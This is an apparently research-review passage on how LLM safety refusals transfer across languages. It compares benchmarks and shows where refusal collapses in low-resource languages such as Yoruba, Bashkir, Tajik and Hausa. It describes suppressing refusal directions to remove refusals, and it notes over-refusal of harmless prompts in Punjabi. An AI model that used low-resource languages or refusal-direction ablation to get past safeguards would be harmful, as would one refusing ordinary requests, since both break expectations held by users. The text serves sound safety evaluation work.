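| 12: adds Italian, Korean, Dutch | 5 of 17 | 85.3 | 79.0 |

Training the classifier on four languages instead of two raised its scores sharply, but adding more languages hardly helped. Going from four to twelve added about one point to the average on the team's own test. Even if that whole gain came from the eight added languages, they would have improved by only about two points each. The classifier must have been nearly as good in those languages before it was trained on them, which is good evidence of transfer.

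The averages combine scores for languages in the training set with scores for eight that were never in it (Czech, Danish, Finnish, Hebrew, Polish, Portuguese, Russian and Swedish), so they don't show how those eight scored separately. All eight have too much text in Common Crawl to count as low-resource by the cut-offs that Aziz and colleagues use.

Training only in English did much worse. An earlier NVIDIA classifier, built on the same model but trained in English, scored 86.3 on English prompts, 56.5 on Arabic and 50.0 on Japanese, and averaged 63.9 over nine languages. Llama-3.1-8B, with no training as a classifier, averaged 77.6 when given the new classifier's instructions. The earlier classifier may have had different instructions, but the comparison suggests that English-only training can make a model worse at recognising harm in other languages, and that much of the multilingual classifier's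 ability in new languages came from the model it was built on.

How well a classifier transfers across languages is a poor guide to whether a chat model will refuse harmful requests. The classifier only has to choose between fixed labels, which are the same in every language. A chat model has to detect that a request is harmful and then decline it, and it may fail at the second step because most of its training has taught it to be helpful. A good classifier score in Finnish therefore shows that a model can learn to tell harmful Finnish text from harmless text, but not that a chat model would refuse in Finnish. False alarms also lower the classifier's score, but they don't affect a compliance rate.

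A developer could use a filter that transfers well to protect users in languages where the chat model often complies with harmful requests.

### A direct test of English-only training

*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) reports the experiment closest to this question, because the researchers controlled which languages the refusal training included. Their dataset, RefusEU, covers English, German, Italian, French, Spanish, Portuguese, Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

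They started with two versions of Llama 3.1, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, that other people had modified to remove most refusals. They then used DPO to train the models to prefer refusals to harmful answers. The English-only training set had 2,889 examples, and the full set had that many in each of the 12 languages. They tested the models on 1,400 harmful requests per language and measured the attack success rate, which is the share of requests that got a harmful response. This is close to a compliance rate, but replies that neither refuse nor do harm don't count as successes.

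| Refusal training | 8B, average of 12 languages | 70B, average of 12 languages | 70B, Slovenian |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4% | 67.9% | 73.3% |
| English only | 2.5% | 5.1% | 19.8% |
| Six high-resource languages | 3.2% | 2.9% | 11.1% |
| All except English | 2.1% | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| All 12 | 3.5% | 0.5% | 1.5% |

Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that English-only training is not sufficient. They are right about the larger model, which after English-only training gave harmful responses to 0.05% of requests in English, 13.5% in Slovak and 19.8% in Slovenian. Training in all 12 languages gave better results, but it also used twelve times as many examples, which may explain part of the improvement. However, training in the six high-resource languages used six times as many examples as English-only training, and the model still gave harmful responses to 11.1% of requests in Slovenian.

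In the smaller model, however, English-only training worked slightly better on average than training in all 12 languages. Even in the larger model, English-only training eliminated more than 90% of the harmful responses. The experiment therefore provides some of the best evidence that refusal training transfers, although it also provides the clearest case against relying on English. Whether the transfer is sufficient depends on the rate of harmful responses a developer is willing to accept in the worst language.

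Although the smaller model succeeded, it answered in the language of the prompt much less often after English-only training, with drops of nearly 40% in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. The larger model almost always answered in the user's language. Switching to English may have made it easier for the smaller model to refuse, although the experiment doesn't establish this. A Slovenian speaker who gets a refusal in English has not received a harmful answer, but may not understand the reply.

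Some of the improvement may also come from the models refusing more requests of any kind. The training set contained only harmful requests, and the preferred answer was always a refusal. On a small set of ordinary tasks, such as rephrasing a sentence, the smaller model's answers became less correct, especially in the languages with less data.

### Transfer from languages other than English

The researchers also trained the smaller model in one language at a time. English training worked best, leaving an average attack success rate of 2.7% over the other 11 languages, compared with 3.7% after French training, 8.9% after Spanish and 22.0% after Latvian. Refusal transferred far better from a language with a lot of data to one with little than the other way round. After English training the rate in Latvian was 6.2%, while after Latvian training the rate in English was 35.0%.

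Krasnodębska and colleagues report that refusal transfers better between related languages, but in this model, English training was more effective than training in a related language. After Spanish training, the rate was lower in Portuguese (1.9%) than in any other language except Spanish, but English training brought the Portuguese rate down to 0.4%. Lithuanian is Latvian's closest living relative, yet Lithuanian training left a rate of 13.8% in Latvian, more than twice the rate after English training.

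English-only retraining might carry over less well in an entirely new model. Llama 3.1 had gone through safety training before anyone removed its refusals, so a few thousand English examples may have revived behaviour it had already learned in several languages. The original 8B model, with its refusals intact, had a rate of 0.6% in English and 33.7% in Slovenian. After removal and English-only retraining, the Slovenian rate was 2.1%. How a developer trains a model to refuse can therefore affect how far refusal spreads as much as the language of the training does.

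Some of the differences between languages may come from the requests, because the team generated them separately in each language instead of translating a common set.

### The languages the evidence covers

In all these experiments, the researchers left the held-out languages out of the safety training, but the pretraining data still included them, often in large amounts. Krasnodębska and colleagues describe Polish and Czech as low-resource, but Polish makes up more than 1% of Common Crawl, which puts it in the high tier by Aziz and colleagues' cut-offs. All 12 languages in Krasnodębska and colleagues' study are Indo-European, use the Latin script and are official languages of the European Union. Because of these advantages, a failure in Slovenian is more worrying than the same failure in a language with fewer of them, and success in Portuguese is only weak evidence that safety training would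 carry over to Khmer.

Yoruba is the only language of sub-Saharan Africa in any of the four experiments, and the only language in PolyRefuse in which refusal collapsed. One language isn't enough to tell whether the problem is general. It may be, since Lemofouet and colleagues conclude from their review of the wider literature that safety training in English does not transfer reliably to low-resource languages.

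The case for transfer is much stronger for languages with about as much text as Dutch or Danish. If a model refuses reliably in English and several other languages, it will probably refuse most harmful requests in an untested language of this kind. This is only a rough prediction, since Llama's compliance rate was about 2% in English but 29% in Korean.

Testers also have to make the prediction separately for each model. Joshi and colleagues gave harmful prompts to several chat models and judged the responses with their own classifier. Gemma-2-9B responded safely 95.8% of the time in English and 95.2% on average in eight other languages. A small NVIDIA model, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-4B, did slightly better in English, at 97.1% with its step-by-step reasoning turned off, but averaged only 67.3% in the other eight and fell to 35.9% in Hindi. A tester with only the English results would have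 had no reason to expect this difference.

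## Languages in which refusal collapses

In Wang and colleagues' 14-language test, refusal collapsed only in Yoruba. Later tests have found other languages where it collapses, which suggests that Yoruba is not an oddity. However, some of the most alarming published figures are weaker evidence than they seem.

In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach found that GPT-4 refused nearly all harmful requests in English but answered more than half of them in some low-resource languages, as Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues (2026) recount in *Position*. Few researchers have looked for further cases. Of the 207 safety studies Lucas and colleagues reviewed, only 18 meaningfully evaluated low-resource languages.

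### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

In *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, Ivanova (2026) extended Wang and colleagues' dataset to Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. Belarusian is a Slavic language close to Russian. Bashkir is a Turkic language spoken mainly in the Bashkortostan region of Russia. Tajik is so close to Persian that speakers of the two can largely understand each other.

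Ivanova translated the requests with Google's software and sent them to Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an openly available model with about twice as many parameters as the Qwen model that Wang and colleagues tested. Like Wang and colleagues, Ivanova used the WildGuard classifier to judge the responses. The table also gives each language's class in Joshi and colleagues' scheme, where 5 means the most data.

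| Language | Compliance rate | Class | First-language speakers | Family or branch | Script |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 4.9% | 5 | 380 million | Germanic | Latin |
| Belarusian | 24.7% | 3 | 5.1 million | Slavic | Cyrillic |
| Yoruba | 61.5% | 2 | 47 million | Niger-Congo | Latin |
| Bashkir | 87.9% | 1 | 1.1 million | Turkic | Cyrillic |
| Tajik | 92.0% | 1 | 8.4 million | Iranian | Cyrillic |

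Compliance rises with every step down in class, and refusal collapsed in all three languages from classes 1 and 2. The number of speakers predicts compliance much less well. Yoruba has nine times as many speakers as Belarusian, but its compliance rate is two and a half times as high.

Having a close relative with far more text online, Persian, was not enough to make Qwen refuse reliably in Tajik. People write Persian in the Arabic script and Tajik in Cyrillic, so a word that sounds the same in both languages shares no letters. Ivanova did not test Persian, so Qwen may refuse poorly there too. Sharing a script with Russian was not enough for Tajik or Bashkir either, although the smaller Qwen model complied with only 9.6% of harmful requests in Russian.

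Belarusian resembles Russian and shares its script, which may be why it did so much better than the other two, but it also has more text of its own than they do. Testing a language that has very little text but shares a script with a large relative, as Silesian does with Polish, would help separate the two explanations.

The experiment covers one model and three new languages. Ivanova, who is not a native speaker of any of them, checked the translations using knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Persian, and was least confident about Bashkir. The paper reports no check of WildGuard's labels in these languages and no refusal rates for harmless requests.

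The compliance rate also overstates harm. In Belarusian, Qwen failed to refuse about 24% of the requests, but the attack success rate was only 16%. The difference may be larger in Tajik or Bashkir if Qwen writes those languages badly. Even so, the compliance rates in those two languages are so far above half that modest errors in translation or judging could not explain the collapse in refusals.

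### Correcting for languages with little refusal left

Wang and colleagues found that refusal directions from English, German, Chinese and Thai were nearly interchangeable, but the models already refused most harmful requests in all four languages. Ivanova repeated the experiment with directions from English, Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, suppressing each in turn and measuring compliance in all four.

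The raw results are misleading. With the Tajik direction suppressed, Qwen complied with 92.0% of the harmful requests in Tajik, which looks like a large effect. But it had complied with 92.0% before. Ivanova therefore divides the change in compliance by the largest increase that was possible:

$$\Delta = \frac{c_{\text{after}} - c_{\text{before}}}{1 - c_{\text{before}}}$$

A Δ of 1 means that suppressing the direction removed all the remaining refusals, and 0 means that it changed nothing. Suppressing the English direction raised compliance in Tajik from 92.0% to 99.1%, a gain of 7.1 percentage points out of a possible 8, so Δ is about 0.9. In Belarusian, compliance rose by 75.1 points out of a possible 75.3, so Δ is almost 1. Without the correction, the English direction would seem to matter about ten times as much in Belarusian as in Tajik.

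The next table gives Δ for every combination, calculated from Ivanova's compliance rates.

| Source of the direction | Effect in English | Effect in Belarusian | Effect in Bashkir | Effect in Tajik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Belarusian | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Bashkir | 0.0 | 0.3 | −1.3 | −0.9 |
| Tajik | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

Transfer is asymmetric: the English direction has a strong effect in Bashkir, but the Bashkir direction has almost none in English. Transfer also varies by degree rather than simply working or failing. The compliance rate in Belarusian is above the limit that Wang and colleagues set for a safety-aligned language, yet the Belarusian direction works nearly as well as the English one in English and Belarusian, and less well in the other two languages.

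Ivanova concludes that the Bashkir and Tajik directions don't reliably change refusal in any language. This conclusion fits Bashkir better than Tajik. Ivanova counts the Belarusian direction's effect in Tajik as successful transfer, and the Tajik direction had about as much effect in Belarusian.

The correction also magnifies noise when few refusals are left. In Tajik, a change of two percentage points in compliance moves Δ by 0.25, and Ivanova's 95% confidence intervals for compliance there extend up to about three points either way. But the Δ of −1.3 for Bashkir is more than noise. Compliance in Bashkir fell from 87.9% to 72.2%, so Qwen refused more often after its supposed refusal direction was removed.

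One reason may be where in the model Ivanova looked. At layer 30, where the English and Belarusian directions came from, the Bashkir direction had almost nothing in common with the English one. The two were most similar around layers 35 to 40. Qwen may therefore have a usable refusal signal in Bashkir that this experiment missed.

Strengthening the English refusal direction cut Qwen's compliance with harmful requests in Belarusian from 24% to 1%, but left it at 41% in Bashkir, down from 88%, and 43% in Tajik, down from 92%. The mechanism behind English refusals therefore also affects responses in these languages.

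### Four West African languages

All these results come from open models. In *LSR*, Faruna (2026) tested a commercial model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, in January 2026. The model refused about 90% of harmful requests in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala, a language with about two million speakers. Taken at face value, refusal collapsed in Hausa and Igala and was borderline in Igbo.

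The rates are much less certain than Ivanova's, because Faruna used only 14 requests in each language. Each request accounts for about seven percentage points, more than the gap between Yoruba and Igbo. If Gemini refused five of the 14 requests in Igala, the 95% confidence interval for its refusal rate would run from roughly 16% to 61%.

The requests also differed in framing. The English ones were blunt, while those in the other languages included a story, a role or a claim of historical interest. Faruna reasonably wanted them to sound like something a native speaker might write, but a model may comply more often with requests framed this way in any language. Faruna says that language mattered more than framing but gives no separate refusal rate for framed requests in English.

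A program judged the responses by looking for English phrases of refusal, such as an apology or a statement that the model can't help. It also counted any response under 20 words as a likely refusal. Faruna acknowledges that if Gemini refused in Hausa at greater length, without such a phrase, the program recorded compliance. The error could be large, since a model that answers people in their own language will usually refuse in it too.

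Even the benchmark's summary score needs care. Faruna defines it as the share of English refusals that disappears in the other language:

$$\text{RCD} = 1 - \frac{\text{refusal rate in the language}}{\text{refusal rate in English}}$$

For Igala this gives 1 − 35/90, or 0.61, but the published score is 0.55, which is 0.90 minus 0.35. The scores for the other three languages are also simple differences.

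The remaining evidence shows that failures occur but doesn't give a good estimate of how often. Faruna describes a harmful answer in each of the four languages, and none of the matching English requests produced one. Earlier figures for GPT-4 also make a real gap plausible. According to Lucas and colleagues, Shen and others found that GPT-4 produced harmful content for 1% of harmful requests in English, 32% in Hausa and 38% in Igbo. The Hausa and Igbo rates are serious but below the threshold for collapse. To find out whether Gemini's rates were really higher, someone would have to use the same framing in English and have speakers of each language judge the answers.

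### What 12.8% agreement means

IndicSafe, the benchmark of 12 South Asian languages, is best known for finding that safety judgments agreed across languages only 12.8% of the time. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri count agreement only when a model's responses to all 12 translations of a prompt get the same label, so a prompt counts as a disagreement even if only the Odia response differs. The low rate therefore doesn't necessarily mean that safety almost completely fails to transfer between languages.

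Even a fairly safe model will rarely get safe labels in all 12 languages. If a model had an 85% chance of a safe label in each language, independently of the others, all 12 would be safe only $0.85^{12}$, or about 14%, of the time. A rate of 12.8% is therefore compatible with a model that has no weak language.

The models in IndicSafe were less safe than that on average, and their responses agreed across languages more often than chance would predict. GPT-4o labelled each response as safe, unsafe, a refusal or ambiguous. If every model had kept its overall shares of the four labels but the labels had been independent across languages, the labels in all 12 languages would have matched only about 2% of the time. They actually matched about seven times as often, so a model's response to a prompt in one language helps predict its responses in the others.

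Many of the disagreements also don't reflect a difference in safety. The judge's instructions counted a response with an appropriate refusal as safe, but they also included a separate label for clear refusals. A model that explained in Hindi why it would not help and refused flatly in Tamil could get two different labels for equally harmless answers. The researchers collected one response per prompt in each language, with some randomness in the choice of words, so part of the disagreement would probably have appeared if they had asked twice in the same language.

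Pattnayak and Chowdhuri also report milder results. Majority agreement on harmful prompts was 63.3%, and consistency across languages ranged from 58.0% for Mistral-7B to 84.8% for Grok-3. This consistency measure must be looser than unanimity, because ten rates in that range can't average 12.8%.

The share of unsafe responses is a better indicator of collapse. It was 49.5% for Qwen1.5-7B and 45.5% for Mistral-7B, both small open models, but 2.6% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 1.0% for Grok-3. These shares include responses to harmless prompts, which made up a quarter of the total, and the judge also counted factual errors as unsafe, so they are not rates of compliance with harmful requests.

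The totals across all 12 languages limit how often the safer models can have failed in any one of them. Grok-3 gave about 59 unsafe responses to 6,000 prompts. Each language had 330 harmful prompts, excluding deliberately ambiguous ones. If all 59 unsafe responses had been to harmful prompts in a single language, Grok-3 would have answered 18% of that language's harmful prompts unsafely. The same calculation gives 48% for Claude Sonnet 4. By the judge's labels, then, neither model can have answered more than half of the harmful prompts unsafely in any of the languages.

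The judge's labels are imperfect, though. Pattnayak and Chowdhuri examined 400 responses and found 33 unsafe ones that the judge had labeled safe. That is 8.25% of the sample, more than eight times Grok-3's rate of unsafe responses under the judge's labels. The judge's labels also matched people's less often in Nepali and Punjabi than in Hindi.

IndicSafe does show a different kind of failure clearly. Mistral-7B refused 61.6% of harmless prompts in Punjabi.

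### Current frontier models

In the languages for which results exist, the latest models from the leading developers do far better. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, from September, reports a test on harmful requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin and Russian, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, reports the same kind of test. The company measures the harmless response rate, the share of responses that don't help with the harm, whether or not they refuse outright.

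The headline figures pool all seven languages, so they could hide a poor result in one of them. The last column shows the highest rate of harmful responses that any one language could have, assuming each language supplied a seventh of the prompts and every harmful response came from that language.

| Model and setting | Harmless response rate | Highest possible harmful rate in one language |
|---|---|---|
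| Fable 5.1, no added instructions | 94.67% | 37% |
| Fable 5.1, in the claude.ai app | 99.53% | 3% |
| Opus 5, no added instructions | 96.34% | 26% |
| Opus 5, in the claude.ai app | 98.54% | 10% |

Under that assumption, harmful responses can't have passed 50% in any of the seven languages. But if Hindi supplied only 5% of the prompts, a total failure in Hindi would still fit Fable 5.1's 94.67%. Such a failure is unlikely. Anthropic attributes most of the difference between Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 to one subject, illegal drugs, where Fable 5.1 tended to decline and then give too much practical detail. *Section 8*, a third party's summary of the system card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, reports minimal differences between the same seven languages.

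Without added instructions, Fable 5.1 refused none of the harmless requests in the seven languages and Opus 5 refused 0.09%, so these models did not score well by refusing everything.

None of the seven languages is low-resource by the Common Crawl cut-offs, and a test in these languages would have missed the collapse in Qwen2.5-7B. In results from Wang and colleagues, and from Aziz and colleagues for Hindi, the model complied with an average of 17% of harmful requests across the seven languages and no more than 34% in any one of them. In Amharic, it complied with more than 95%.

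Some evidence on commercial models comes from languages with less text. In Zhang and colleagues' test, every GPT, Claude and DeepSeek configuration complied with less than 7% of harmful requests across ten languages. Even if all of that compliance had occurred in Bengali, Swahili and Javanese, the average for those three would be below 24%. But most of these models are now outdated, and some of the others tested, including Grok, were least safe in English.

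In the government institutes' ten-language exercise, safeguards in other languages also tended to lag only slightly behind those in English, although the gap varied with the type of harm, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Multilingual LLM Evaluations of 6,000 Prompts Advance Global Model Safety*.

Apart from the early GPT-4 result, all the collapses with reasonably firm figures are in open models with 14 billion parameters or fewer. Larger size may help, since Qwen's compliance rate in Yoruba fell from 74.0% in the 7-billion-parameter version to 61.5% in the larger one, but the larger version still failed. Faruna's results for Gemini suggest that commercial models may have the same weakness, but don't establish how severe it is. For the 2026 Claude models, the published results rule out collapse only in languages where even a small open model mostly refuses.

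### Which languages would have given warning

Amharic, Yoruba, Bashkir and Tajik have little in common except a shortage of text. They come from four families or branches, use three scripts, and range from about a million first-language speakers to tens of millions. All four are in class 1 or 2 of Joshi and colleagues' ranking of languages by available data. Refusal doesn't always collapse when text is scarce, since Gemma refused 72.7% of harmful requests in Amharic, but none of the firm cases of collapse is in a language with plenty of text.

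Qwen2.5-14B's compliance rate in Tajik was 92.0%. Among the other languages in Ivanova's test, only Bashkir, the only other class 1 language, came close, at 87.9%. A tester who used Belarusian to predict the Tajik rate would have estimated 24.7%, which is 67 points too low, even though both languages are Indo-European and use Cyrillic. Yoruba is unrelated to Tajik and uses another script, but a tester could at least have learned from its 61.5% rate that refusal can collapse in this model.

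Tests in the languages that most benchmarks favour would have revealed almost none of this collapse. Apart from Yoruba, the highest compliance rate for the smaller Qwen model in Wang and colleagues' test was 23.4%, in Korean. A tester therefore needs some languages from the bottom classes, even if their family or script differs from that of the untested languages.

If refusal collapses in Yoruba, testers should expect at least as much trouble in languages with less text. But reliable refusal in Yoruba is only weak evidence that a model will refuse in Bashkir or Tajik, where Qwen's compliance rates were 26 and 31 points higher than in Yoruba.

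## Whether models fail to recognise harm or fail to refuse

When Qwen answers a harmful request in Amharic that it would have refused in English, it may have failed to recognise that the request was harmful, or it may have recognised the harm and answered anyway. A behavioural test gives the same result either way, but the two explanations lead to different predictions about untested languages.

### What each explanation predicts

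If models comply with harmful requests because they don't recognise the harm, they should do so mainly in languages they read badly. A model that handles ordinary tasks well in Tigrinya should also refuse harmful requests in Tigrinya, and a later version that has learned more of the language should refuse more of them without any new safety training.

If models recognise harm but fail to refuse, a model can handle a language well and still comply with harmful requests in it. Good results on ordinary tasks would then not show that the model is safe in that language, and its harmful answers would be more dangerous because they would be fluent. The problem might be easier to fix, though, because the developer would only have to connect refusal to a signal of harm that the model already has.

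Some non-refusals fit neither explanation well, because the model has understood too little to give a harmful answer. In *The Language Barrier*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) sorted GPT-4's responses to harmful requests into harmful, harmless and irrelevant ones. At least 98% were relevant in each of the high-resource languages, but only 65% to 82% in the low-resource ones. Their published 32% harmful rate for Hausa excludes irrelevant responses. Of every 100 requests, GPT-4 refused about 52, answered 24 harmfully and replied irrelevantly to the other 24. A tester who counted every non-refusal as compliance would report 48%, twice the share of harmful answers.

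*TukaBench* (2026), a benchmark for African languages, also found that many responses missed the point, neither giving a harmful answer nor refusing. Aziz and colleagues' low-tier results probably include some such responses, since their judge counted them as non-refusals.

### A weaker signal that still separates

Aziz and colleagues set out to test whether models fail to recognise harm. The table shows the average share of harmful requests that each of their three models refused, with languages grouped into tiers by their share of Common Crawl.

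| Tier | Languages | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High (above 1%) | 10 | 85.6% | 83.5% | 94.5% | 87.9% |
| Medium (0.1% to 1%) | 7 | 74.4% | 69.8% | 92.5% | 78.9% |
| Low (below 0.1%) | 6 | 28.8% | 32.5% | 70.3% | 43.9% |

The researchers found a refusal direction in each model by comparing its average activations for harmful and harmless requests in the ten high-tier languages. A request's position along this direction is its harmfulness score. Suppressing the direction cut refusals in the high-tier languages to nearly zero in Qwen and below 15% in the other two models.

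They then scored requests in the other languages along the same direction and measured the AUC, which is the probability that a harmful request scores higher than a harmless one. The AUC was above 0.85 for most languages and far above chance even for the worst. Several combinations of model and language had a high AUC and a low refusal rate. But harmful requests in low-tier languages scored lower on average than those in high-tier languages, so fewer of them reached the range in which the models usually refuse.

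A model can separate harmful from harmless requests and still fail to refuse the harmful ones. Suppose, for example, that it refuses any request that scores above 6.5.

| Language | Scores of four harmful requests | Scores of four harmless requests | AUC | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7, 8, 9, 10 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1.0 | 4 of 4 |
| B | 3, 4, 5, 7 | −1, 0, 1, 2 | 1.0 | 1 of 4 |
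| C | 1, 3, 5, 7 | 0, 2, 4, 6 | 0.63 | 1 of 4 |

The model refuses equally rarely in B and C. In B, it recognises harm but fails to refuse. Every harmful request scores higher than every harmless one, and lowering the threshold to 2.5 would make the model refuse all the harmful requests and none of the harmless ones. The same change in C would make it refuse three harmful requests and two harmless ones, because there the model largely fails to recognise harm.

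Most of the low-tier languages looked more like B than C. When Aziz and colleagues artificially strengthened the signal, refusal recovered in many of these languages, although they needed a larger boost than high-tier languages did. This is causal evidence for the action explanation.

This finding is weaker evidence that the models recognised harm itself. The harmful and harmless requests came from different collections, so a direction that separates them could partly reflect differences in subject and style. A stricter test would use harmless requests about the same dangerous subjects.

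### What 32 examples per class changed

If the signal is present but shifted, a few examples in a language might be enough to correct the shift. Aziz and colleagues trained a small classifier on the models' activations and used its output for each request to adjust the signal before the model answered. They trained one version only on high-tier languages, and another on those languages plus 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests in the target language.

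The table shows how selectively each model refused in the six low-tier languages, measured as its refusal rate for harmful requests minus its rate for harmless ones. The last column covers the harmful requests that each model still didn't refuse with the 32 examples, and gives the share that the classifier had flagged as harmful.

| Model | Unmodified | High-tier data only | With 32 examples per class | Remaining failures already flagged |
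|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3 points | 38.6 | 42.4 | 67.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.1 points | 75.6 | 79.6 | 6.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 26.6 points | 19.0 | 41.5 | 50.3% |

With the examples, the three models refused an average of 67.2% of harmful requests in these languages, up from 43.9%. Refusals of harmless requests rose by about three percentage points, to 12.7%. The adjustment closed about half the gap between the low and high tiers. Scores on a test of general knowledge hardly changed.

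Nearly all of Gemma's remaining failures were requests that the classifier had missed, which fits the recognition explanation. Most of Qwen's were requests that the classifier had flagged but the model answered anyway. The most extreme case was Qwen in Amharic, where the classifier flagged 83.6% of the harmful requests but the refusal rate rose only from 4.4% to 32.2%. Llama's remaining failures were split about equally between missed and flagged requests.

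The cause of a model's failures could also vary between languages. The classifier missed 89% of Qwen's remaining failures in Burmese but only 23% in Amharic. A tester who finds the cause in one low-tier language therefore can't assume it is the same in another.

For an untested language, the version that used only high-tier data is more relevant, because it needed nothing from the target language. It helped Qwen and Gemma but made Llama less selective than with no adjustment. Borrowing examples from another low-tier language also had mixed results. Gemma's classifier did almost as well with borrowed examples as with examples from the target language (F1 scores of 0.908 and 0.912, where 1 is perfect), but Llama's score fell from 0.804 with target-language examples to 0.628 with borrowed ones. Sharing a family or script with the target language made no consistent difference, but six languages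 are too few to settle that.

Aziz and colleagues also tried the method on the Indonesian benchmark IndoSafety. In formal and colloquial Indonesian and three regional languages, the unmodified models refused only 6% to 16% of the harmful requests, while the classifiers flagged about 95% of them. This very large gap suggests that the models recognised harm but failed to refuse, but a classifier that flagged everything would have scored even higher, and the harmless requests used for comparison came from a different test set.

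### Under 10% of the English signal

Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) reached a more pessimistic conclusion about the same kind of signal in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*. They built a dataset called LoDNA in four African languages (Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili). Native speakers corrected machine translations of harmful English requests, then wrote a second version of each, adapted to local culture.

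For English, the researchers subtracted the average activations for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones to get a difference $r_{\text{en}}$. They did the same in each African language to get $r_l$, and calculated how much of the English difference reappeared there:

$$\text{retained component} = \frac{r_{\text{en}}\cdot r_l}{r_{\text{en}}\cdot r_{\text{en}}}\times 100\%$$

A value of 100% means that harm shifts the activations as far along the English direction as it does in English. At zero there is no shift along that direction, and a negative value means a shift the opposite way. These are the results for the literal translations, in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters:

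| Model | Amharic | Hausa | Swahili | Twi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 2.1% | −0.6% | −7.4% | 3.7% |
| Llama | −7.4% | −1.6% | 27.3% | 5.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | −1.2% | 1.0% | −1.1% | 8.6% |

Only Swahili in Llama retained more than 10%. The culturally adapted requests gave similar results, so unfamiliar cultural references can't be the main reason for the low figures. The models gave standard refusal phrases an average probability of only about 1%, although they could have refused using different wording.

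Oppong and colleagues conclude that the models encode the meaning of these requests but do not pass it on to whatever produces refusals. This is close to the explanation that models recognise harm but fail to refuse. In one example that supports it, Mistral answered a harmful Swahili request in coherent, grammatical Swahili. But in other outputs native speakers found repetition, copied prompts and switches into unrelated languages, which suggest more basic problems with language. Qwen2.5's Amharic was often so corrupted that the model may have been unable to write a recognisable refusal.

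### Whether the two studies conflict

A language can have both a low retained component and a high AUC. The retained component measures the average gap between harmful and harmless requests' scores as a share of the gap in English, while AUC depends on how the gap compares with the spread of scores within the language. Suppose harmful requests in English score 10 points higher than harmless ones on average. In another language, three harmful requests score 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4, and three harmless ones score 0, 0.2 and 0.4. The average gap is 1 point, so the retained component is 10%, but the AUC is a perfect 1 because every harmful request scores higher than every harmless one.

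That explanation doesn't work for negative values. If harmful requests score lower than harmless ones on average, the AUC will normally be below 0.5, yet Aziz and colleagues found values far above 0.5 in every language. Some of the negative values are too close to zero to matter, such as those for Amharic in Qwen2.5, where the retained component was −1.2% with literal translations and 0.5% with adapted ones. But for Amharic in Llama it was clearly negative with both, at −7.4% and −7.6%, so the studies do seem to disagree there.

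The methods differ enough to explain this. Aziz and colleagues chose the layer in each model where the direction affected refusal most, while the retained components described above all come from layer 16. Ivanova's results for Bashkir showed how much that choice can matter. The requests also came from different test sets. Using ten languages instead of English alone is a less likely reason for Llama, because suppressing either direction had a similar effect on its refusals.

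Aziz and colleagues have the stronger evidence about causes because they changed the signal and saw refusal change with it. Oppong and colleagues only observed the models, and they describe their evidence as correlational. They also warn that tokenizers break Amharic into so many fragments that this may distort the measurements before any refusal mechanism acts. Both studies found a weaker signal in low-resource languages, and neither supports the idea that an English refusal mechanism activates automatically in every language the model can read.

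### Reward models that can't tell safe from unsafe

Weak recognition of harm can also cause problems earlier, during training. Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually relies on a reward model to score the chat model's responses. Testers measure a reward model's accuracy by giving it pairs of responses and counting how often it scores the better one higher, so guessing would give an accuracy of about 50%.

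Shen and colleagues trained a reward model, built on Llama 2 7B, with preference data translated into high- and low-resource languages. It was right 63.3% of the time in the high-resource languages and 49.4% in the low-resource ones, which included Hausa, Igbo and Urdu. Before any safety training, the chat model's harmful rate was 77.4% in the high-resource languages and 80.4% in the low-resource ones. Training it with the reward model lowered those rates to 66.0% and 78.0%, which widened the gap from 3 points to 12.

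The two explanations are connected. If the reward model can't recognise a harmful answer in Igbo, the chat model gets no useful training in refusing harmful Igbo requests, even if its own activations distinguish those requests from harmless ones.

Lucas and colleagues use the 49% to 50% figures to argue that safety training after pretraining is structurally ineffective in low-resource languages, whatever the size of the model. One small reward model from 2024 is weak evidence for such a broad claim, especially since its accuracy was poor even in high-resource languages. Lucas and colleagues acknowledge that the figures come mainly from Shen and colleagues and need independent replication.

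A wider set of reward models did less badly, but in languages with more text. Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) found in *M-RewardBench* that the ten best reward models were, on average, about six points less accurate on safety questions in other languages than in English. *CroCo* (2026) reports that newer reward models do better still on the same benchmark. None of the benchmark's languages is low-resource by the Common Crawl cut-offs, so it can't show whether accuracy still falls to chance in Hausa or Igbo.

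There is some evidence that it does in other languages. *RELIC* (Ghosal, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compared a reward model's scores for safe and unsafe responses in English, Hindi and Bodo, a language of northeast India. The safe and unsafe scores formed separate groups in English and Hindi but overlapped heavily in Bodo, much as in language C above. Showing a reward model well-chosen examples, some from related languages with more text, raised its accuracy by about 13 points in Bodo and 24 in Santali. A reward model whose accuracy is near chance in a language may therefore still have some usable knowledge of it.

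High accuracy doesn't guarantee comparable scores either. Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, gave reward models and AI judges the same material in 23 languages. Most chose the better response more than 90% of the time, but they tended to give higher scores in languages with less text available. One reward model was 93% accurate in English and 87% accurate in Ukrainian, yet with a single cut-off for all languages it accepted 23% of the English responses and 67% of the Ukrainian ones. As in language B, the model still usually ranks the better response higher, but its scores shift, so a filter with the same cut-off for every language would let more harmful text through in Ukrainian.

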